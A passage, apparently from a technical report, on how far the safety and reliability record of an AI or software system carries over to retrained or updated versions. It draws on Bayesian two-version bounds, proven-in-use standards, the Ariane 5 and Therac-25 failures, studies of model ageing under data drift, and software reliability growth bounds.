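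Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim for A. If φ is 1, B needs no miles of its own, because the "only A good" scenario is ruled out and A's miles count fully for B. B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8.

Even a small doubt about whether A's safety carries over to B can take many miles to resolve, because only miles in B can reduce it. Clean miles in A are evidence against both being dangerous, since a dangerous A would probably have killed someone by then. They are not evidence against only A being safe, because a nearly perfect A would have produced the same clean record whether or not B was safe.

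The proportions are the same for less demanding targets. Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent fails on no more than 1 task in 10,000, and was 90% sure beforehand that the old version failed on no more than 1 in a million. About 7,500 tasks without a failure would support the claim for the old version. A new version would need about 2,100 more at φ = 0.99 and about 19,000 more at φ = 0.8.

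A's record reduces the testing B needs, though not by as much as one might hope. B needs 170 million miles, whereas someone with no prior beliefs about B would need 275 million by the 3/n bound. Zhao and colleagues say that discarding what is known about A and testing B from scratch may be unwise. A needed only 69 million miles, although B is probably at least as safe. They consider this comparison unfair to B, because the 69 million figure relies on 90% confidence that A meets the engineering goal, while the only belief stated about B is the weaker one that it is probably no worse than A.

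### When a longer record for A hurts B

At φ = 0.99, the formula requires no miles in B when the record in A is between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles. Above 14 billion, B needs testing again, and the required mileage grows without limit as A's record gets longer. At φ = 0.8, the formula always requires at least about 160 million miles in B, however long A's record is.

The problem, as with correlated tests, is that even a good system is unlikely to produce a very long clean record. At the rate ε, a car would cause about 1.5 deaths in 14 billion miles, so a clean record of that length fits better with A being nearly perfect. The worst-case prior always pairs a nearly perfect A with a bad B, so under that prior the record is also evidence that B is dangerous.

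Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider a worst case in which an excellent old version makes a bad new one more likely. They expect readers to object and agree that experience wouldn't usually support this scenario, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule it out. They recommend treating an absurd worst case as a warning that the assessor may have left out something the evidence supports, or made a mistake in turning the evidence into formal beliefs. The absurd prior may also be the extreme case of a family of plausible ones, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome.

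### What kind of improvement is it?

The 2021 paper examines more closely where φ comes from and finds that two engineers who both say "B is probably no worse than A" may mean different things.

If B is A with a known fault removed, B is probably at least as good, whatever A's failure rate was. The repair may have introduced new faults, and the developer can estimate the chance of that from how often it has happened in similar projects. If the chance of improvement doesn't depend on how good A is, a clean record for A leaves φ, the probability that B is at least as good as A, unchanged. Salako and colleagues model this approximately, by requiring φ to be the same within each of several ranges of A's failure rate. When A's record is long, this form of the belief requires B to drive fewer miles than any other form they compare. If B is instead a new product, built to the same specification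 by better methods, the belief that it is at least as good rests on what the two methods usually produce. A long clean record suggests that A turned out unusually well, which makes it harder for B to match.

Direct evidence about B also helps. Suppose φ is 0.95, the human rate is rounded to 10⁻⁸, and A has 75.5 million clean miles. By their formulas, B needs about 79 million miles if assessors have 90% prior confidence that A meets the engineering goal, and about 51 million if they also have that confidence in B. However, weak confidence in an improvement may add nothing. In one of their models, with 90% prior confidence in both versions, the result is the same for any φ between 10% and 90%. They warn assessors not to choose whichever form of belief gives the most favourable answer.

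Adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system gives an unusually good reason for a high φ. The new system can fail only on demands where both the old system and the monitor fail, so its failure rate can't be higher than the old system's. Some doubt remains, because additions occasionally interfere with the existing system.

The other is a test environment deliberately made harder than real use. If testers make the difficult types of demand more frequent and change nothing else, the system will fail at least as often in testing as in use. For example, the invented model from the first section failed five times as often when 10% of its demands were hard as when 1% were. The argument fails if the testers are wrong about which demands are hard.

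### Proven in use

Engineers dealt with reused components long before machine learning. A proven-in-use argument uses a component's service history as evidence that it is safe enough. Several safety standards accept such arguments under certain conditions.

The standards require the item and its use to match the record. Salako and colleagues describe IEC 61508 as accepting only the history of an identical system under identical conditions, and say one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, defend the strict reading on statistical grounds. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The old users never entered that combination, so the record contains no failures from it. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it,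 the software will stop doing its job, even though the new inputs otherwise match the old ones. In practice the standard leaves some room. The chip maker Analog Devices says in a post, *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, that IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis of any differences between the old and new operating environments, which would be pointless if every difference disqualified the record.

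The record must also be long enough. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, IEC 61508 requires 95% confidence, which means 30 million failure-free hours by the 3/n bound. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the 3 in the bound to 1.2 and the requirement to 12 million hours. At 70% confidence, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing.

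The 2003 edition of EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling, recommended a million operating hours and at least two years' experience with different equipment for its two strictest levels, along with a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that the standard gave no further explanation. By the 3/n bound, a million hours without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, while the limits for the two strictest levels in IEC 61508 are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, so the recommendation makes sense only as part of a larger argument.

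Finally, the record must be complete. Schäbe and Braband require users to record every failure and all operating time, including periods when a unit is out of service. Ladkin and Littlewood go further and require perfect failure detection. Field data seldom meet these requirements. Analog Devices mentions failures that a redundant system hides, glitches that users tolerate and never report, and spare units that count as in service while they sit in a warehouse.

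Learned models meet these conditions unevenly. The table compares a model retrained on new data, a model that runs on a vendor's computers, and an unchanged model with a new prompt (the standing instructions it receives with each task) or new tools.

| Condition | Retrained model | Model run by a vendor | New prompt or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical item | No, training may have altered any part of it | Only if the vendor offers a fixed version and customers can trust that it stays fixed | The model is identical, but the whole system isn't |
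| Comparable use | Yes, if users and tasks stay the same | For a customer's own past tasks, but not for the vendor's total across all customers | Often not, because the model now meets different inputs and can take different actions |
| Enough exposure | Starts again from zero | Often large for the vendor and small for each customer | Starts again for the new combination |
| Complete failure reporting | Possible if the owner checks the results | Unlikely, since customers see errors that the vendor never hears about | Possible, but the old checks may miss failures that the new tools cause |

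Retraining violates the most important condition for carrying over a record, which is that the component stays the same. Schäbe and Braband say that even a component with a corrected fault usually counts as a different component. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace which functions a correction affects. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argue that nobody can analyse the effects of retraining in such detail, so the whole system needs revalidating after any retraining.

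When a prompt changes, the record of the complete system doesn't carry over without an argument that the change was harmless, even if the change looks minor. The vendor's model stays the same, so its general test results still apply to it. But statistically, a changed prompt resembles the maintenance mode, because a single new instruction can put the model into a situation that never occurred in the record. For example, an agent that could previously only draft payments may now be able to send them.

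IEC 61508 is also about to change. The published edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes listed by IEC (2026) include a revised annex on "proven in use", with new explanations and examples. They also include the incorporation of a separate specification on reusing existing software into the software part, and new requirements for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that worked before.

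The new edition defines three classes of AI-related software technology, but the 2025 draft of its software part (IEC, 2025) limits its AI requirements to references to outside guidance. One of these documents, the technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Another is the TS 22440 series, whose part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. A separate document on AI in road vehicles, PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), discusses how to apply ISO 26262. An engineer who wants to rely on a learned model's history will therefore have to take the conditions for doing so from one document and the guidance on AI from others.

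### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband write that the designers reused an entire Ariane 4 subsystem, the platform that measures the rocket's position and motion. The computer had a workload limit of 80%, so the Ariane 4 programmers protected only four variables against values too large to convert. They left three unprotected, including one for horizontal motion, because they believed that the physics of the flight kept their values small or that the margin was large.

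On Ariane 4, a value related to horizontal velocity stayed small enough for the software to handle. Ariane 5 followed a different path with greater horizontal acceleration, and the value became too large. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the autopilot treated their error messages as flight data. The earlier success had also led the engineers to test less. A simulation of the new flight path with the old software might well have revealed the fault before launch.

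The record was weaker than it looked, even for Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 missions without an error, including flights after 1996. By the 3/n bound, 116 clean missions are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 39 launches. But even a thousand clean missions would have been no better as evidence about Ariane 5, because none of them would have included the new trajectory. In the two-version model, the software was unchanged but the setting was new, and nobody had good grounds for a high φ. The programmers had left the variable unprotected because of an assumption about the old setting.

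Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to patients in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. It reused code from earlier machines in which hardware interlocks, physical devices that block an unsafe beam, had protected patients from software errors. Therac-25 left that protection to software. Removing an independent safeguard can add to, but never reduce, the situations in which a system fails dangerously, so the older machines' good record was evidence about the code and interlocks together. Interlocks can also keep failures out of the record. If one stops a bad beam and the operator starts again, the patient is unharmed and the software fault probably goes unreported.

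Schäbe and Braband assess how much evidence of safety Therac-25's own record provided on the day before the first incident. With eleven machines in service, the first since 1982, and an assumed 20 patients a day, they estimate about 50,000 treatments and generously count each as an operating hour. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508 would require 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the machine would not have qualified even if all its failures had been reported.

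They then describe two of its faults, both present from the start. In one, a counter that served as a warning flag occasionally overflowed to zero, which made the software skip its safety checks. The other appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators became fast enough to do that only with practice. The software was the same, but months of use had changed the operational profile, and those same months would normally have made people trust the machine more. The same could happen with an AI agent whose users learn to give it longer and harder tasks.

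### Justifying confidence in an update

Neither accident shows that old records are worthless. Salako and colleagues point out that small changes only rarely reduce reliability drastically, and that ignoring useful evidence is most troubling where evidence is scarcest, as it is for systems that must almost never fail. Starting from zero after each change can also discourage repairs, because a developer who must repeat the whole test after correcting a known fault may be tempted to leave the fault in.

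A developer's history of updates is one possible source for φ. With the uniform prior, three harmless updates in a row justify a φ of 0.8, and it takes 98 to justify 0.99. The earlier updates must also resemble the new one, and someone must have verified that they did no harm, which is difficult if the harm is rare. Few AI developers could document such a run of updates, and the regressions OpenAI admitted in GPT-6.2 would interrupt one.

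Regression tests provide more direct evidence. The company could run both versions of its agent on the 10,000 old tasks and look for any that only the old one completes. It shouldn't rely on the overall score because, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes, a net gain can hide failures on cases that the previous version solved. If the new version breaks none of the 10,000, then by the 3/n bound it breaks at most about 3 in 10,000 tasks of the same kind. That would be reassuring for an office assistant, but it is very little evidence about a fatality rate of one in a hundred million miles, for which φ has to come mostly from other evidence.

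Repeated testing makes it more likely that a harmful update will be accepted. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. A team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes also fits the model to the tests. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that revise their own learning, therefore recommends statistical control of such errors, and fresh evidence or a correction when developers use test feedback repeatedly. It also recommends running the old and new versions under both stable and changing conditions, to separate the effects of the update from those of the surroundings.

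Bounding the change can make the question smaller. If engineers can show that an update affects only payments in foreign currency, the record for all other tasks still counts, and they can concentrate new tests on those payments. This is often possible for a rule or a tool that surrounds a model, and hardly ever for the model's own weights. (Medical regulators can approve some planned changes in advance on similar grounds.)

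To judge how much of a system's record carries over to a new version, a company has to know which evidence depends on which component. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes recording which checks the developers ran on which component versions, and marking a check as out of date when any of those components changes. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) automates part of this for the camera-based emergency brake of a factory vehicle. It expresses each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula, so that a query can find the pieces that no longer hold after a change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems whose models, data and tools keep changing, and requires timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions. These methods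 can identify outdated test results, but they can't establish that the new version is safe.

When the model changes, an unchanged safety subsystem is probably the best reason for confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple monitor without machine learning prevents nearly all accidents, a self-driving car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the driving model evolves. They call this only a first approximation, because a new model makes different mistakes. Suppose the old model sometimes drove too fast towards parked cars, and the monitor reliably braked. If the new model no longer does that but occasionally pulls out in front of fast traffic, a monitor that looks only for fixed obstacles will not react. The monitor's record covers the old model's errors, so developers need to find out what kinds of errors the new model makes before relying on the monitor.

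## Experiments with models left unchanged while the data move on

A company that never updates its model keeps the model's track record intact, but the training data get older every month. To measure how this affects performance, researchers take several years of dated records, train a model on everything up to a chosen date, freeze it and test it on later records. They repeat the test with other dates because a single starting date might fall just before an unusual year.

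The results fill a grid in which M_ij is the performance of a model trained on data up to period i and tested on period j. Cells with j = i measure each model's performance on fresh examples from its own period, and cells with j > i measure its performance on later periods. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines decay as the difference between the two groups' averages.

A falling score is not always a sign of ageing. If flight delays were simply harder to predict in one year than in the year before, a brand-new model would do worse too. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of models for health records, therefore compares an old model with a new one on the same year's data:

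ageing effect = average over t of (AUC_t − AUC_(t−Δ)) / AUC_t

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50%. AUC_t is the score of a model trained on data from year t, and AUC_(t−Δ) is the score of one trained on data from Δ years earlier. Both models are tested on data from year t. If the new model scores 80% and the old one 76%, the ageing effect is 4/80, or 5%. Most of the experiments below compare a model only with its own earlier performance, so their figures can also include changes in how difficult the task is.

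### The 91% figure

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) presented what they called the first analysis of AI "aging". They used 32 datasets from four industries: two weather series from Basel, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports, and the daily closing prices of 11 stocks. They trained four common types of model on each dataset, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. The types were ridge regression (a linear formula that penalises large coefficients), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and a neural network.

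They kept only pairs in which the model performed well at first, explaining 70 to 90% of the variation in the outcome. They also excluded data in which the outcome changed abruptly, because a failure after an obvious break would be unsurprising.

The test simulates 20,000 deployments with random starting dates and ages. Each model trains on the year before its starting date t₀ and then makes predictions dT days later. Its relative error is

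E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means that the typical error is about 41% larger. The median was close to 1 just after training, so the later losses were not simply a matter of models that had never worked on fresh data.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs, which is 116 or 117 of the 128. They give no threshold for how large or how lasting a rise in error had to be, so a slight upward trend and a collapse may count equally. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and what disturbs one airport or stock often disturbs the others. The figure shows that ageing was common under these conditions, but it doesn't estimate the share of deployed AI systems that get worse or measure how much accuracy they lose.

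The pairs aged in several ways. In some, the error grew gradually, at most linearly, and occasionally fell for a while. In others, the model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error stayed fairly steady while the gap between the better and worse deployments widened, a change that would not appear on a dashboard that shows only averages. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons or jumped between a few typical values.

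Vela and colleagues' results support the claim that visible drift is a poor guide to which models will fail, since some models stayed accurate for several years despite clear shifts in the data. They go further than their evidence when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift and that its true causes should be corrected in the models. A frozen model of these types always gives the same output for the same input, so its average error can't change unless the inputs or the right answers do.

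### Why models age at different rates

On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then began to degrade, while ridge regression, with the same training and test data, stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues don't establish why, but different types of model treat unfamiliar values differently. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so if a stock never closed above $100 in the training year, the forest can't predict a price of $120. A linear formula can, which makes its predictions more accurate if the trend continues but less accurate if it reverses.

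Models also rely on different clues. Holzinger and Colletti trained networks to classify American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns, scored about 92.8% on portraits from the period they were trained on and lost nearly 14 points on later years. A small network with no image structure built into its design scored 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. Maps of the most influential pixels showed that a convolutional network relied mainly on the area around the eyes, while the simpler type of network used the whole picture. Fine details separate the sexes well within one period, but hairstyles, clothing and image quality change over time.

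The model that loses least isn't necessarily the one to buy. The convolutional networks still averaged 79% on later years, against about 62% for the small network, and they lost their lead only in the most distant years. A buyer who plans to retrain every two years should probably take the more accurate model. (The smaller networks of each type also tended to lose less than the larger ones, so size may explain part of the difference.)

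A model that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. Holzinger and Colletti used the language model DeBERTa-v3 without changing its weights. It was the most stable model when they used it to help predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, but it lost 6.5 points, about twice the typical loss, when they used it to sort scientific papers by subject.

### What a stable first year predicts

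A model that has worked well for a year has at least been used in every season. This matters because some of the model errors on Vela and colleagues' flight and patient data followed a 365-day cycle, even though the data showed no obvious seasons. A model can therefore look worse after six months than after twelve, and its owner should compare its errors in the same month of different years.

Recent performance also predicts near-future performance fairly well. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open language models on 12 collections of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering medical questions. Predicting that next year's score would equal this year's gave average errors about a third smaller than using the mean of all earlier years. The latest scores can therefore be more useful than an average over a long record. Forecasts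 were worse the further ahead they looked, and the largest errors grew most.

A stable first year is therefore better evidence about the second year than about the fifth. But it doesn't rule out a sudden failure even in the second year. Some of Vela and colleagues' models performed well for a long time and then broke down without any particular change in the data to explain it.

### Losses per year

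The best-known tasks for this kind of experiment come from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) and cover portraits, satellite images, news headlines, scientific papers and hospital records. Malware detectors face faster change, because attackers write new programs to get past them. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. *Moirae* (2026) includes a test of an older detector, CL-Malware, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016.

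The last column below shows the loss divided by the time from the end of training to the middle of the test period. For CL-Malware, it uses the change between the two test years.

| Task and source | Training data end | Tested on | First score | Later score | Rough loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female, from portraits (Yao and colleagues) | 1970 | 1970–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 0.9 points |
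| Land use, from satellite images (Yao and colleagues) | 2015 | 2016–17 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4 points |
| Return to hospital within 15 days (Yao and colleagues) | 2013 | 2014–19 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 4 points |
| Topic of a news headline (Yao and colleagues) | 2015 | 2016–18 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 6 points |
| Android malware, CL-Malware (*Moirae*) | 2016 | 2017 and 2021 | 92.5% | 61.5% | 8 points |
| Android malware, F1 score (Haque and colleagues) | 2014 | 2016–17 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 19 points |

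These rates are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because models seldom lose accuracy at a steady rate. The portrait models did better on portraits from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86. Haque and colleagues' best detector lost about 38 points by 2016–17 but only another 12 by 2018–25. Results can also vary widely between training runs. For models predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC fell from 90.9% to 72.9%, with a standard deviation of nine points between runs.

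The choice of datasets matters even more. Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which models showed substantial, gradual losses, so their benchmark can't be used to estimate how common ageing is. Their abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but with ordinary training the drop across the six tasks averages 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The CL-Malware figures come from a paper that promotes a rival method. The researchers report that their method, which needs no training on older apps, stayed between about 87 and 92%.

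The type of error can also change. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Haque and colleagues' best detector missed 1.7% of malicious apps at first and 64% in 2018–25, while the share of harmless apps it flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Staff who checked only the alarms would see fewer mistakes each year and might conclude that the detector was improving.

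Adding more kinds of evidence helps only sometimes. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) combined features of an app's code with its behaviour when running and the structure of its function calls. For one type of detector, the best combination raised the F1 score from 35.7 to 47.9 on apps from long after the training period, but it brought no gain on apps from soon after.

In health care, a model's average performance may also stay steady even though the model has gone out of date for a group of patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) therefore looks for changes by outcome and patient group as well as by date.

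### Language models and later facts

Most of these models are far simpler than today's language models. Ageing is harder to measure in language models because their training text spans many years, developers often give only an approximate cutoff date, and the training data may have included the test answers.

Thomas and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training small models of 411 million parameters from scratch, each on a single year of web text. They compared every model with one trained on the test year itself. The disadvantage of the wrong year grew smoothly with distance, and it was larger for models that had to predict later text than for models that had to predict earlier text. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, found a similar effect in news summarisation. A model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than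 one updated monthly. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word.)

Results for large commercial models depend on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on two benchmarks with dated items. Both models were worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. The news articles end in 2020, years before OpenAI released the models, so the news trend probably reflects how well the training data cover each year rather than the models' ageing.

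A model asked about facts from after its cutoff may decline to answer, which is at least easy to notice, or give an outdated answer. *TiEBe* (2025) tests models on notable world events. Their accuracy was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022, but most of them refused to answer far more often in the final period. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, summarises a test in which eight language models often gave outdated medical verdicts because older literature dominated their training data. It also cites evidence that newer models, though more capable, often lose accuracy faster on questions about the future.

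Giving a model recent documents doesn't fully prevent its accuracy from declining over time. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on forecasting questions generated from each day's news, and accuracy declined even when the models received recent articles.

The way researchers write the questions can affect whether they find a decline. In *Test of Time* (2025), models did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from abstracts of scientific papers when the abstracts were published after the models' training cutoff. The decline disappeared on multi-step questions that a language model had written from the same kind of source. One explanation is that models can fill in the blanks from memory if they saw the abstract in training. If so, part of the decline comes from inflated scores before the cutoff.

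*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) looks for such inflation in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems. It compares a model's results on problems from before and after its cutoff, using models with later cutoffs to correct for changes in difficulty. For one DeepSeek model, the estimated advantage on earlier problems was 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The clearest jumps came two or three months before the model's cutoff, so the paper does not claim to have detected leakage at that date.

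An agent can also become less reliable while its model stays frozen. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that this happens as the memory agents store between sessions drifts, for example when they compress old notes or fail to revise them properly. Their replies can still look well formed.

### Causes of ageing

The first cause is a change in the inputs while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *WILDS* (2020) cites a hospital model whose performance dropped after a switch between electronic record systems. Patients with the same illness still needed the same prediction, but their data arrived in a different form. The mix of cases can also change, for instance when one subject starts to produce many more scientific papers.

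The second cause is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, as with the slang word "sick". Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase once used mainly in computer security that later became more common in machine learning. A model that sorts papers by title would keep assigning papers with this phrase to security. Engineers can often detect changed inputs by comparing new data with old, but they need fresh, correctly labelled examples to detect this kind of change.

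Feedback occurs when a model's decisions alter the data. Haque and colleagues describe malware authors who disguise their code to evade detectors, so a successful detector gives them a reason to change the features it uses. Language models also change the text that later models learn from. In two of Thomas and colleagues' web collections, the estimated share of AI-written text stayed flat until ChatGPT was released and then rose sharply, although web text had been changing in other ways long before then.

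Simulated deployments mostly leave out feedback, because they replay data recorded when nobody was acting on the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will soon return, and nurses phone everyone it flags. If the calls work, fewer of these patients come back, and correct warnings look like false alarms. The model's measured accuracy would fall even though the system was working as intended. Retraining on the new data could then make the model rate the same patients as low-risk, and nurses would stop calling them.

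### Retraining

Retraining on recent data often helps. Thomas and colleagues adapted a language model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed budget for expert labels. Spending the budget on examples from the latest year instead of all earlier years raised the next year's accuracy by 2.63 points on average. In other experiments, they trained models further on a single year of text. The latest year was always the best choice for medical abstracts, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for scientific papers from arXiv.

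Discarding old data can also increase errors. Vela and colleagues found that a neural network trained on three months of weather had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year, because it missed most of the seasons. A longer history covers more situations but includes more outdated ones.

The way a model is updated can do more harm than the age of its data. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training on all past periods at once with training on one period after another, which gives the latest period more influence. Training in sequence raised accuracy on future arXiv papers from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3% and the AUC for predicting hospital deaths from 72.9% to 63.4%. One known risk of such updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. Neither method used data from after the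 cutoff, so the experiment shows how an update can go wrong but doesn't measure the benefit of newer data.

Regular retraining also requires recent data with correct answers, a rule for when to start (a later section covers alarms for drift) and a process that works reliably without close supervision. Vela and colleagues note that even the random seed can affect the result, and that health care and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of how to test malware detectors fairly over time, reports that the detectors may not stay consistent even with retraining.

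Madaan and colleagues looked for a cheaper method by averaging the weights of past models and by extending the trend in those weights into the future. No method consistently did better than using the latest model.

Retraining a model that is still accurate may bring almost no gain, and the new version has to start building a record again. The owner can check whether retraining helps by testing the old and new models on the latest labelled data. In 97% of cases in Thomas and colleagues' experiments, a test on the most recent year of data correctly showed whether it was better to train on all past data or only the last five years. On general web text, a test on five-year-old data was right only 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

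## Failure records of conventional software as it ages

Retraining a model is roughly like repairing an ordinary program, in that somebody notices a failure and changes the system to prevent it from happening again. Conventional software has much longer records of failures and repairs than learned models do, and these show that accidental failures become rarer with use and repair, quickly at first and then very slowly. Security flaws are less predictable, because attackers also learn more about a program as it ages.

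### A bound that needs no failure data

A reliability growth model is a formula for how the failure rate falls as users run into faults and developers remove them. In the simplest case, a program starts with N faults. Each causes failures at its own constant rate, and developers remove it as soon as it causes its first failure. The program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of the remaining faults.

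Nobody knows these individual rates in advance. *Software reliability* reports an experiment with repeated runs on independently generated inputs and concludes that the rates vary widely enough to invalidate many popular growth models. In that experiment, each correction cut the software's failure rate by roughly the same percentage.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to set a limit without knowing the rates. A fault with rate λ is still in the program after t hours of use with probability exp(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore

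λ exp(−λt)

After 10,000 hours, faults of different sizes contribute as follows:

| Average time between failures from this fault | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution, in failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 0.000009 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 0.000001 |

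Frequent faults have almost certainly gone by then, and rare ones are probably still there but hardly matter. The worst faults are those that cause a failure about once in the time the program has already run. Calculus confirms this, because the derivative of λ exp(−λt) is zero when λ = 1/t. At that value a fault contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. For N faults this gives

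expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et)

A program that started with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail at most about 0.0037 times an hour, or once in 272 hours. This bound applies to the average over all possible outcomes, so an unlucky program can fail more often. Doubling the hours halves the bound. Lowering it to one failure in a million hours would take almost 37 million hours of use.

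The bound is usually too pessimistic because it assumes that all N faults have the worst possible rate at the time of the estimate. If the rates are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the program in the example fails about 0.0009 times an hour, roughly a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield also describe a tighter version that uses the failure rate at release. For a telephone exchange that at first failed about once a day, its prediction was within a factor of three of the actual rate by the time failures came about once a year. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive another, less pessimistic bound from how a program's structure spreads out its fault rates. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002) extends the original theory to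 the probability of running for a further period without failure.

All of this depends on a good estimate of N. Developers can guess it from the length of the program, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard whose writers gave no guidance on predicting reliability from this kind of development data, because they had no confidence in the results. Bishop and Bloomfield's own checks relied on counts of known faults, which a developer does not have at release. In an experiment with three versions of one program, they used the 31 faults found in testing, and most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. For the telephone exchange and two older sets of data, they assumed 1.5 times the number of known faults, and the fit was reasonable in the long run.

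### Changed use and bad repairs

The derivation assumes that the operational profile stays the same and that every repair works and immediately follows the first failure. Violating some of these assumptions undermines the result more than violating others.

A new kind of use can raise the failure rate the most, at least for a while. Suppose the program in the example spent its 10,000 hours on domestic payments, and that 50 of its 100 faults can appear only in foreign ones. When the owner switches it to foreign payments, those 50 faults have had no exposure. After 100 hours of the new work, the bound is 50/(e × 100), about 0.18 failures an hour, or 50 times the old figure. Once the program has spent 10,000 hours on each kind of payment, the bound is 0.0018 for either, the same as after 20,000 hours of mixed use. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore expect a saw-tooth pattern, with a peak in failures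 each time users explore a new part of the program. They suspect that new installations, each with its own pattern of use, explain some of the telephone exchange's poor results after years of service. Use can also shift without any decision by the owner. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that turned its faults into failures changed.

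A faulty repair matters less in the long run. If a developer removes one fault after 9,000 hours but creates another, the new fault has had only 1,000 hours of exposure by 10,000 hours, and it can contribute up to ten times as much to the failure rate as one of the original faults. By 100,000 hours, that ratio falls to about 1.1. The same reasoning applies to faults introduced by upgrades, as long as developers add them only occasionally. If they add faults as fast as they remove them, the failure rate may never settle.

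If a fault has to cause five failures before anyone can identify it, the bound is five times as high, at 5N/(et). If nobody repairs the faults, the failure rate stays the same however long the program runs.

### Adams on rare faults

In 1984 Adams studied how much customers gained from fixes to IBM software. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise his main observation that a small proportion of a system's hidden faults causes most of its failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes before a fault causes trouble comes from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults found early in the product's service life. After hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to install most fixes only once the fault had caused trouble.

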